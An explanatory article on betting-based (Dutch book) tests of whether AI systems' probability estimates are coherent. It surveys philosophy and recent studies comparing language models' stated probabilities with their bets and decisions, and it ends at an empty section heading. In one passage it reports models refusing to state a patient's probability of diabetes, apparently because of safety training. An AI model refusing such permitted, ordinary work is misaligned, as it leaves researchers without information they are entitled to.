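# Betting games as a test of probability estimates in AI systems

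## Probabilities as betting prices

A betting test checks an AI system's probabilities by treating them as prices. Suppose a language model puts the chance of rain in London tomorrow at 70%. The tester treats that figure as an offer to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A second program, the bettor, then looks for a combination of trades at the system's quoted prices that makes money whatever happens. If one exists, the system's probabilities contradict one another, and the tester can tell before knowing whether it rains. The idea is about a century old and began as an answer to the philosophical question of what a probability means when it describes one person's uncertainty about one event.

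### The standard bet

In the usual form of the bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* takes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the buyer pays a price qS at the start and receives a stake S if the event happens, or nothing if it does not. Each side's net gain or loss is as follows.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | S − qS | −(S − qS) |
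| Event does not happen | −qS | qS |

The number q is the betting quotient. Since the stake only scales the bet, one can also call q the price of the event, meaning the cost of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

If q = 0.7 and the stake is $10 on rain, the buyer pays $7, so she gains $3 if it rains and loses $7 if it stays dry. The seller receives the $7 and owes $10 if it rains, so he loses $3 if it rains and gains $7 if it stays dry. For someone who thinks rain is exactly 70% likely, the buyer's side is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0 on average, and so is the seller's. The same is true for any stake S and any price q that matches the person's probability, because q(S − qS) − (1 − q)qS = 0. At a price of $7, someone who thinks rain is 80% likely would want to buy (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = $1 of expected profit), and someone who thinks it is 60% likely would want to sell.

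A negative stake is a bet against the event. Setting S = −10 in the buyer's column gives payoffs of −$3 if it rains and +$7 if it does not, which is the seller's position. Buying a $10 bet on a dry day at a price of 0.3 gives the same payoffs. A price of 0.7 for rain therefore implies a price of 0.3 for no rain, if the same bet is to cost the same however it is described.

### Belief as something one can measure

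De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed the betting interpretation independently and at almost the same time. Ramsey wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti published first, in 1930, and set out the theory at length in *La prévision* (1937).

Ramsey asked what it could mean to believe something to a certain degree. He considered measuring the degree directly with an instrument, and then judging it by the believer's feeling of conviction. He rejected the second idea because people feel practically nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly. Gillies, in *The subjective theory* (2000), gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is quite certain that it will nourish rather than poison him and feels nothing in particular about it, but he does eat it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of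 a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it, and a bet is an action with a number attached. He saw betting as an ordinary kind of action, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

Einstein gave meaning to the claim that two distant events are simultaneous by describing how to check it with light signals. De Finettiextended this idea beyond physics. *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* reproduces a passage in which he argues that any notion is an empty word until somebody says how to verify, in practice, a statement that uses it.

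Gillies describes the resulting procedure as an experiment in which a psychologist tries to measure how strongly Mr B believes that some event will occur. Mr B names his price q before the psychologist chooses the size of the stake and which side of the bet Mr B must take. The order matters because Mr B would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high price if he knew he would be selling. Gillies compares him to a share dealer, who will lower his valuation if he knows that a customer has shares to sell. If the dealer doesn't know whether the customer means to buy or sell, his safest answer is what he really thinks the shares are worth.

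A betting price could measure a belief that already exists, or the belief could be nothing more than the price. De Finetti spoke of an "operational definition" of probability, which suggests the second view, but Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that he meant only a criterion that makes probability measurable. The best evidence is that de Finetti worried about the measurement going wrong, for instance because people might not care enough about the bet. No such error would be possible if the price were the belief. Ramsey was not an operationalist either, according to Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. In his short 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of his earlier essay and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility,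 the probability-weighted average of how much they value the possible outcomes. This later reading is much easier to apply to a machine, because a tester can check whether a set of prices is consistent without first deciding whether a language model believes anything.

### What the measurement assumes

The calculations above assume that every dollar is worth the same as every other, but people do not value money that way. A man who has only £500 and thinks rain is 70% likely may well refuse to pay £350 for a ticket worth £500 if it rains. If the most he would pay is £250, the price suggests a belief of 0.5. Gillies proposes keeping stakes small relative to the person's wealth. Ramsey had objected that very small stakes distort prices in a different way, because people are reluctant to bother about trifles, and he replaced money with a measure of utility. Gillies thinks this is worse than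 the original problem, since it requires comparing things like an hour's swimming with an hour's reading, and he stays with modest sums of cash.

The procedure also needs a single price at which a person will either buy or sell. Real dealers quote two, a lower one for buying and a higher one for selling, and a cautious forecaster might buy the rain ticket at 60 cents, sell it at 80 and refuse to trade in between. She might also refuse to bet at all, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, always avoids a loss. Philosophers have responded by imagining *forced* betting, where a person must post prices and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses.

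Treating a betting price as a probability also assumes that the bet doesn't affect the event. Offering a tired runner a ticket that pays $10,000 if she finishes the marathon gives her a new reason to finish, so the price she would pay for it no longer shows how likely she thought she was to finish before the offer. The same problem arises when an AI system quotes a price on its own success at a programming task and then does the task knowing about the bet. A tester can avoid this by choosing events the system can't influence.

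De Finetti also conceded that it is a fiction to give beliefs exact numerical values. He thought the fiction was useful, as in any application of mathematics, provided nobody expects the result to be more precise than the inputs. The same caution applies to AI systems. If a system rounds the probabilities of three equally likely outcomes to 33% each, they total 99% instead of 100%. This is strictly a contradiction, but a sensible tester would give it little weight.

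### The game with an AI system

In the AI version, the system plays Mr B's part. The tester picks a list of events and asks the system for the probability of each, and the answers are the prices. The bettor, usually ordinary code, sees the whole list before it sets a stake for each event, positive to buy from the system and negative to sell to it. The bettor needs only the prices and the logical relations between the events (which exclude each other, which imply others, and which together cover every possibility).

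Suppose the system quotes 0.7 for rain tomorrow and, in answer to a separate question, 0.4 for a dry day. The bettor sells it a bet on each at those prices, collecting $1.10 in total. Each bet pays $1 if it wins, and exactly one will win, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents. A set of bets that is certain to lose for the side that quoted the prices is called a *Dutch book*. To settle this game, the tester only has to work out the profit in each possible case. The same method works for events decades away, which is a large practical advantage over scoring forecasts against results.

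Other tests do require knowing the outcome. Whether 0.7 was a good price for a bet on rain depends on the weather, so the tester must choose events whose outcome somebody can eventually check. De Finetti applied probability only to such events, and Gillies notes that betting cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law.

Neither kind of test requires anyone to exchange money. The guaranteed loss occurs only if someone places and settles the bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contradictory prices do not make an actual loss inevitable. If the bettor took the wrong side of both weather bets, the system would be certain to gain 10 cents. The loss matters as a symptom of the contradiction in the prices, which exists whichever side the bettor takes.

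Playing for points makes some of the idealisations true by rule. Each point can be worth as much as the last, and the system can be required to take either side of a bet. But a language model answering a question about rain may lack Mr B's reason for naming an honest price, which was that a dishonest one could cost him money. It may also have no indication that anyone will bet on its answer. Even if its prices are consistent with one another, that doesn't show it would act on them.

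### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Prices that admit no Dutch book are *coherent*, meaning that they agree with at least one probability distribution. Coherence depends only on how the system's prices relate to one another, not on what happens. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Accuracy* is how close each forecast is to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (q − x)² over all forecasts, where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

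Four imaginary forecasters show how much these can differ. Each gives a price for rain and a price for a dry day on each of ten successive days, and it rains on seven of them.

| Forecaster | Price of rain | Price of a dry day | Coherent? | Calibrated on rain? | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.7 every day | 0.3 every day | Yes | Yes | 0.21 |
| Sharp | 0.9 on the wet days, 0.1 on the dry | 0.1 on the wet days, 0.9 on the dry | Yes | Slightly off | 0.01 |
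| Confident | 0.1 every day | 0.9 every day | Yes | No | 0.57 |
| Careless | 0.8 every day | 0.3 every day | No | Slightly off | 0.22 |

The confident forecaster is coherent and badly wrong. Her two prices add up to 1, so a bettor relying on logic alone cannot be sure of winning money from her. But a bettor who knew the local climate could pay her 10 cents every day for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and would come out $6 ahead. The careless forecaster's prices don't add up to 1, so he loses 10 cents a day to anyone who notices, yet his forecasts are a far better guide to whether to carry an umbrella. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts either. The steady forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

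According to Gillies, de Finetti saw something similar in his own classroom. He had his students name prices for the results of Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

The Brier score has a further use, as a way of obtaining probabilities in the first place. Late in life de Finetti turned against the betting set-up. Berkovitz reports his worry that the presence of an opponent turns the measurement into a game of strategy. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain 70% likely and guesses that the bettor, who seems sure of rain, would buy at anything up to 0.9. She can quote 0.85, sell at that price and expect to make 15 cents on the dollar, and her quote no longer shows what she thinks. So de Finetti moved to a variant of the Brier score, with nobody on the other side. If the forecaster's real probability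 is p and she reports q, the penalty she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. When p = 0.7, her lowest expected penalty is 0.21, the same as the steady forecaster's score. Like the bet, this method assumes that the forecaster cares about the result.

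### How a language model produces a number

A language model works from its *context*, which consists of the question, any instructions and whatever the model has written so far. It uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

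A tester can get a price from a language model in several ways. The simplest is to ask for one and read the figure in the reply, say "70%" for rain. The tester can instead ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities of the next token, if the developer makes them available. If "Yes" has 0.62 and "No" has 0.08, with the rest spread over other ways of starting the reply, then "Yes" has 0.62 / 0.70, or about 89%, of the combined probability of the two answers. The tester can also ask the yes-or-no question a hundred times and count how often the answer is yes. These methods need not agree, because the token probabilities describe which word is likely to come next, while the stated 70% is text the model has produced about rain.

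Because a model's replies are sampled at random, the same method can give different numbers each time. Five requests for a percentage might produce 65, 70, 70, 75 and 80, particularly if the model writes out its reasoning first and that reasoning varies. The tester has to decide whether to use the first reply, the average or the median as the price. Small contradictions between prices may then be due only to random sampling.

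The context matters at least as much. A model that has priced rain at 0.7 in one context has no record of that price when it is asked about a dry day in another. If both questions are in the same context, the model can subtract its first answer from 1. Berkovitz remarks that people often have no probability for an event until an invitation to bet makes them work one out. This is close to the normal case for a language model, which produces its stated figure as it answers and may give a different one if the question is worded differently.

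## Whether a system's stated probability is one it would bet on

The probability a language model states can differ from the one implied by its next-word probabilities, so a tester has to choose which to treat as the system's betting odds before looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that would lose the system money whatever happens. Instead of using either figure, the tester could ask a second model to estimate the first one's probability, or offer the system bets and see which it accepts.

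### Four numbers to choose from

The simplest choice is the figure the system writes down. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a model's written answers to 14 questions about one stock on one day as the prices. The model had to give four decimal places, so rounding alone could give a bettor a profit of at most 0.00005 per unit of total stake. Using the written figure assumes that it is related to how the model behaves elsewhere, but it may only be the sort of number that usually follows such a question. Models may also refuse to give a figure. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), models often refused to state the probability that a patient had diabetes, probably because of their safety training, so the researchers used next-word probabilities instead.

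The next-word method assumes that a model divides its probability between "Yes" and "No" as it would divide its confidence between rain and no rain. But testers often instruct the model to do something else. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models to answer T if they thought an event would happen and F if they didn't. A person who thought rain 70% likely would answer T every time. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would put nearly all its probability on T, and the tester would record a price close to 1. This practical problem is separate from the more general argument that word probabilities cannot act as beliefs.

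*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used neither number, on the grounds that both are poorly calibrated. Instead, a second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the system's written reasoning and assigned each step a belief between 0 and 1. This is close to what a human reader would take from the text. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, who scored fewer than 400 samples between them. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error. If GPT-4o scores every belief 0.05 higher than the text implies, 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for a dry day become 0.75 and 0.35, which add up to 1.10, and the bettor can collect 10 cents because of GPT-4o's mistake.

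Watching which bets a system accepts comes closest to de Finetti's procedure. The tester offers the rain ticket at 60 cents, then 65, then 70, and notes the price at which the system stops buying. The method assumes that the system values the winnings and that nothing else affects its answer. A model trained to be agreeable might take every offer, and one trained to avoid gambling might refuse them all. The offer is also evidence about the weather, since a ticket on sale for 40 cents may mean that rain is less likely than the model's earlier answer suggested.

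Choices also mix beliefs with attitudes to risk. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a way around this, taken from the economists Echenique and Saito. The tester gives the system a budget to divide between tickets that pay a dollar if it rains and tickets that pay a dollar if it stays dry, then repeats the exercise at other prices. Suppose rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 40, and the system buys more rain tickets than dry ones. If each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last, it must think rain is at least 60% likely. If it buys more dry tickets when the prices are swapped, it must think rain is at most 40% likely, and no single belief fits both choices. The tester doesn't need to ask the system for a probability or know its utility function. However, even when one belief fits all the choices, many others may fit them too, so the test may not identify a single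 probability.

### Betting against the stated figure

Pal and colleagues compared models' probabilities directly with their bets on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first gave their probabilities, both as stated figures and through the probabilities they assigned to the next word. In a later prompt, the researchers showed each model the market's probability as a price and required it to bet some of an imaginary $100 on one side.

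The prompt also told the model what to maximise. If the goal is expected winnings, the best bet is to put everything on the side that looks underpriced. If the goal is the expected logarithm of wealth, which penalises large losses heavily, the best bet follows the Kelly criterion: a system whose probability p is above the market price q should wager a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its money. At a price of 0.454 and a probability of 0.554, that is 0.1/0.546, or about $18.30 for every $100 it has.

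A bet counted as a match if it was on the side that looked underpriced given the model's earlier probability. No model had a match rate above 79% in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing would have been.

Bad arithmetic doesn't explain this. When the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75, GPT-4o and both Gemini models made exactly the right wager every time, and only the small Gemma 2 model chose the wrong side. The models also tended to pick the same side of a real question under both goals. They seem to have based their bets on something fairly stable other than the probability they had stated.

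The wording of the betting prompt may be part of the reason. After showing the market price, the prompt instructed the model to form its own estimate of the probability. A model that had given 0.40 earlier might reasonably have moved to 0.50 and bet accordingly. The paper says the researchers told the models the market was fair, but the printed prompt describes the market as "inefficient", which invites disagreement with the price. The match rate also counts a flip from just above the market price to just below it the same as a complete reversal. So the experiment shows that a probability given under one prompt is a poor guide to bets made under another, but it is weaker evidence that a model bets against its own estimate at the moment of betting. All seven models are also old by now.

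Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar gap without showing the models anybody else's price. They told models that a correct answer to an exam question would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would cost λ points and declining to answer would score 0. Answering is then a bet. If c is the probability of being right, the bet is worth taking when

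c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the price of the bet. It is 0.5 when λ = 1, about 0.91 when λ = 10 and about 0.99 when λ = 100.

Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models answered or how confident they said they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 when the penalty was 10 or more. It made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 26% of the time, and the ten models ranged from 12% to 62%. Using a line of outside code to apply the threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence would have cut its average loss, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from 0.54 to 0.09. An explicit instruction to use the confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

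The models probably gave these answers because they have a strong habit of answering questions, which is also the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. If so, the decision to answer reveals very little about how sure a model is, and its stated confidence is the better guide. A tester who read the answers as bets would instead conclude that the models were 99% sure of nearly everything.

### Choices without an assumed goal

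Both experiments assume that a model adopts the goal in its prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid any such assumption in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate context, so that one answer couldn't influence the other, they asked the model either to diagnose the same patient as having or not having the condition, or to defer. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children), with 200 cases per task and five runs of each.

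Nobody knows how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis, but its stated probabilities can still be checked against its diagnoses. Suppose it gives two patients the same 30% probability of illness, and only one turns out to be ill. If that 30% includes all the model's information about the illness, the model should be no more likely to diagnose the sick patient than the healthy one. If it diagnoses the sick patients in such pairs more often than the healthy ones, its diagnoses are using information that its stated probabilities leave out.

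Knowing whether the patient was really ill improved predictions of the model's action in all 16 combinations of model and task, by as much as 23% but by less than 5% in nine of them. After the researchers also accounted for the details of the case, a statistically significant improvement remained in 12. Noise may explain some of the improvement, because stated probabilities for the same patient typically varied by about ten percentage points between runs. A noisy figure can leave out information even if the model's stated probability and its action both come from a steadier estimate.

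Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability made a diagnosis more likely. When the choice was between yes and no, it almost always did, and only Llama's diabetes diagnoses showed significant reversals. Reversals were more common when one of the options was to defer, but GPT-5 at high effort had none on any task.

They conclude that the departures from rational choice are mild for many models and tasks, which is much more reassuring than Pal and colleagues' result. But a model can pass both checks with badly distorted probabilities if they are in the right order. Squaring every stated probability would in principle change neither result, yet it would turn coherent prices of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09, which no longer add up to 1. A betting test depends on the numbers themselves, not only on their order. In the same study, the models whose actions best fitted their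 probabilities did not consistently have the most coherent probabilities.

### Models that place bets in markets

The amount a model chooses to wager might contain information that its forecast doesn't. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Each started with a million units of an invented currency and could wager up to 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Predictions with wagers of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time, while 168 of the 170 with wagers of at least 40,000 were right. The wagers therefore add useful information to a yes-or-no prediction, but Todasco didn't ask for percentages, so the results don't show whether wagers add anything to a stated probability.

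Timing may also explain part of the pattern. Each round had 150 predictions, so a model with a million coins could not average more than 7,000 coins per wager. By the start of the last round, the average balance was over four million. Large wagers were therefore easier to make late in the game, when the models had seen more results and their accuracy had risen from about 75% to 87%.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four models searched the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches, then gave in a single reply their probabilities for a win, draw or loss and a wager of up to $100 in virtual money. Their wagers were very different even though their forecasts were nearly interchangeable. All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

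| Model | Bets | Total wagered | Return | Correlation between wager and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 0.85 |

Grok's betting seems less Kelly-like than Ding and colleagues suggest. They describe it that way because Grok wagered more when it was more confident, but the Kelly criterion depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the price, and Grok's wagers had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. Its forecasts were also very close to the market's, which should have left it with few bets worth making, yet it bet on every match. Claude's negative correlation between confidence and stake isn't necessarily a fault, because a 20-cent ticket on a team with a 30% chance is better value than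 a 70-cent ticket on a team with a 70% chance. Claude often bet against the market's favourite and those bets lost 24%, but this suggests that its probabilities were wrong, not that it ignored them. The returns also come from a single tournament in which favourites did unusually well. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made about 10%.

Profit and loss are a poor way to check whether a model bets on its stated probabilities. *KellyBench* (2026) has models bet on a simulated English Premier League season, building their own statistical models and managing a bankroll. All the frontier models lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. Those losses could come from poor forecasts or from good forecasts with badly chosen wagers.

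In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show that being more accurate than the market is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a profit. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, the market prices it at 0.5 and a forecaster says 0.9. Her estimate is much less accurate than the market's, but she still makes an expected 10 cents on every ticket she buys. In a market with three outcomes, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money by following the Kelly criterion. To address this, Gu and colleagues propose a fixed rule for turning forecasts into bets. In the version that corresponds to the Brier score, the number of tickets bought is proportional to the forecaster's probability minus the market price. They report encouraging returns from a month of trading with real money on Kalshi, an American prediction market. But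 because a formula chose those bets, they provide no information about the model beyond its stated probabilities.

### Incentives for a system with no money

Unlike Gillies's Mr B, a language model in a test has no money to lose. Telling it in the prompt that it will lose $100 may change its answer, as other wording can, but not because the model will be poorer afterwards. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers can usually assume people prefer more money to less, but that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility for a model.

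Their paper contains a useful test of this. In some runs they told the models that squared error, the basis of the Brier score, would decide their score, and in others that absolute error would. Honest reporting is the best policy under squared error. Under absolute error, a forecaster whose real probability is p and who reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

When p = 0.7 this falls steadily as q rises, so she should report 100%. Yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 gave much the same probabilities under either rule as with no rule, allowing for the usual variation between runs. Llama's answers changed considerably, but by about the same amount under both rules. An instruction to reason in a Bayesian way changed all the models' answers more than either scoring rule did. As Yamin and colleagues say, this stability counts in favour of the stated figures. It also suggests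 that the promise of a score was not the reason the models gave honest figures.

Other attempts have had similarly modest results. The penalties that Wang and colleagues announced had almost no effect. With Todasco's invented currency, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Payoffs can have more influence if they change the model itself. A developer can use winnings or scores as the reward in training, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned them. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a scheme like this, in which models learn from past payouts how much to wager on a question. Training on the Brier score could affect a model in some of the ways money affects Mr B. But this incentive would act during training, before the test began, and the tester couldn't create it by adding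 a sentence to the prompt.

### Belief without betting

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to the idea that a degree of belief is a disposition to bet. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), they imagine a Zen Buddhist monk who has opinions about how likely things are but no preferences about how they turn out. He may think rain is very likely, but he doesn't care about winning a dollar, so no price would make him want a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If his degree of belief were the price he would pay, he would have no degree of belief. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which betting behaviour can help us measure but cannot define.

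The objection matters for language models because it is unclear what, if anything, they want. A model might have something like a belief about rain and still place bets that reflect it poorly. In that case, the mismatches Pal and colleagues found wouldn't show that the stated probabilities misrepresented such beliefs.

But a tester can accept everything Eriksson and Hájek say and still use a betting test on a model's outputs. Andrews tests only whether the probabilities that a model reports are coherent. Incoherent probabilities are a problem for a farmer who plans a harvest around them, whether or not the model believes anything. Yamin and colleagues say their method can show that a stated probability could not be the belief of a rational agent who made the model's choices, but cannot prove that the model really believes it.

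This reply limits the result to the outputs that the tester examined. If a model's job is to publish forecasts, its stated probabilities are the right prices to test. If it also trades or makes diagnoses, coherent forecasts are not enough, and she has to test its decisions separately.

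## Guaranteed loss and how to measure it

Suppose one of two parties must win an election, and a system gives each a 60% chance. For each party, the bettor sells the system a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if that party wins. The system pays $1.20 for the two tickets and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same example, with the Democrats and Republicans in the 2024 American presidential election. A third candidate could in principle have won that election, but then neither ticket would have paid and the system would have lost the full $1.20.

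Prices that are too low guarantee the system a loss only if one of the two parties must win. If the system had priced each party at 0.4, the bettor could have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected a dollar whichever party won, but would have lost the 80 cents if a third candidate won.

### The theorem and its converse

Probabilities obey three rules. No event has a probability below 0. An event that is certain to happen has a probability of 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities, a rule called additivity. According to the *Dutch book theorem*, if a set of prices breaks any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss for whoever quoted the prices.

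One bet is enough to guarantee a loss for a system that breaks either of the first two rules. A system that prices an event below 0 will pay someone to take a ticket that can never cost its holder anything. A system that prices an event that is certain to happen at 0.9 will sell a ticket that pays $1 for 90 cents. If it prices the event at 1.1, it will buy the same ticket for $1.10.

Additivity takes three bets. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, with prices a and b, and let c be the price of "A or B". Suppose c is less than a + b. The bettor sells the system a $1 ticket on A and another on B, and buys from it a $1 ticket on "A or B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works out what the system gains or loses in each case:

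| Outcome | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket on "A or B" | System's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1 − a | −b | c − 1 | c − a − b |
| B happens | −a | 1 − b | c − 1 | c − a − b |
| Neither happens | −a | −b | c | c − a − b |

The total is the same negative number in every row. If c is greater than a + b, the bettor reverses all three trades and the system loses c − a − b instead.

Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, showing that prices obeying the rules allow no Dutch book. If the prices agree with a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite set of such bets. The set therefore cannot lose in every possible case.

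Hájek, in a 2008 chapter also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, stresses that the theorem is no use as advice without its converse. A guaranteed loss for incoherent people would be no argument for coherence if coherent people faced one too. Similarly, everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to keep the rule, because people who keep it die too.

The converse also depends on what counts as certain. Someone who obeys every rule of formal logic could still bet against "nothing is both red and green all over" and be sure to lose. In a betting test, the tester decides what counts as certain by listing the possible outcomes, and the prices are coherent or incoherent relative to that list.

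### From a guaranteed loss to irrationality

The theorem is only about prices. Philosophers have mostly wanted a conclusion about beliefs, and Hájek sets out the argument for one in four steps:

1. A person's degrees of belief match her betting prices.
2. If her prices break the rules of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
3. If there is a Dutch book at her prices, a bettor can make her lose whatever happens.
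4. If a bettor can do that to her, she is irrational.

Nobody disputes the second step, which is the theorem. The other steps are all open to objection, and the first is open to objection even for someone who is happy to bet and cares only about money. To work out whether 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket, she needs the probabilities of both winning and losing, and the usual calculation takes the probability of losing to be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. But the system in the election example gives the other party a 60% chance too. If it used that figure for its chance of losing, it would value the bet at 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60, or −12 cents, and would turn it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to the philosopher Brian Hedden. The argument therefore assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

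Hájek's best-known objection is that incoherent prices also allow guaranteed gains. If a bettor bought both party tickets from the system, the system would collect $1.20 and pay out $1. This allows a parallel argument, which Hájek calls the Czech Book argument, which concludes that everyone ought to be incoherent because only people with incoherent prices are open to a guaranteed gain.

His solution is to let people accept bets that favour them as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent forecaster who gives each party a 50% chance would buy both tickets at 40 cents each, for a certain gain of 20 cents. Coherent people can therefore be guaranteed a gain too, but not a loss, because bets that are each fair or favourable by their own probabilities cannot add up to a loss in every case. This restores the difference between coherent and incoherent prices that the original argument needs.

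The argument also assumes that someone who would accept each bet alone would accept them all together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) makes this explicit by using one assumption for the price of a bet on each event and another for the price of a whole book of bets. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to win the price of a newspaper, but he wouldn't take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Hájek gives an example in which placing one bet changes the chance of winning another. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so a bet on Labour makes her good mood less likely.

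Infinite sets of bets cause a worse problem. Hájek borrows a story from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. Whatever else she takes, she is better off with any given piece than without it, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden. A betting test avoids this problem by using a finite list of events, and scoring in points avoids the bus-fare problem. But these rules of the game don't show that a person outside it ought to value a set of bets at the sum of its parts.

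A person with incoherent prices can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bettor who exploits those prices. Hájek compares the possibility of loss to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face it, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. Requiring people to bet helps less than one might hope. Suppose a woman must name a price for a mathematical statement that she knows is either provable or refutable, without knowing which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, while a price of 0 or 1 might be exactly right. She may do better to guess 0 or 1, yet 0.5 seems a much more reasonable opinion.

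### Two prices for the same thing

Even if incoherence did cost people money, this might show only that it was imprudent. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anybody with incoherent beliefs. They would give everyone an excellent practical reason to be coherent, but they wouldn't show that incoherent beliefs were defective as beliefs.

A popular reply is that the Dutch book matters only because it reveals a contradiction, not because of the loss. Ramsey thought that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone described his options, which he considered absurd. Skyrms says in *Coherence* that a contract certain to pay a pound of gold is worth a pound of gold. In the election example, the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar whoever wins, but the system values them at $1.20 and a dollar bill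 at $1, so it breaks this rule even if it never loses a bet.

This is a better argument than the threat of ruin, but it still assumes that two tickets are worth the sum of their separate values. It also misses cases where incoherence doesn't involve two valuations of the same thing. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might be 90% sure of it. She has made only one valuation, but by the strictest standard she is incoherent, because a necessary truth should have a probability of 1.

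Christensen tried to close the first gap by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fault may lie in the combination of those beliefs with those preferences, so the same beliefs may not be defective in agents with other preferences.

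The objection matters much less for a betting test. Scoring in points makes the system a simple agent within the game. The tester also needs to prove less than the philosophers do. The test only has to show that the quoted numbers cannot all be right as probabilities, which follows from the theorem without any claim about irrationality.

### The largest guaranteed profit

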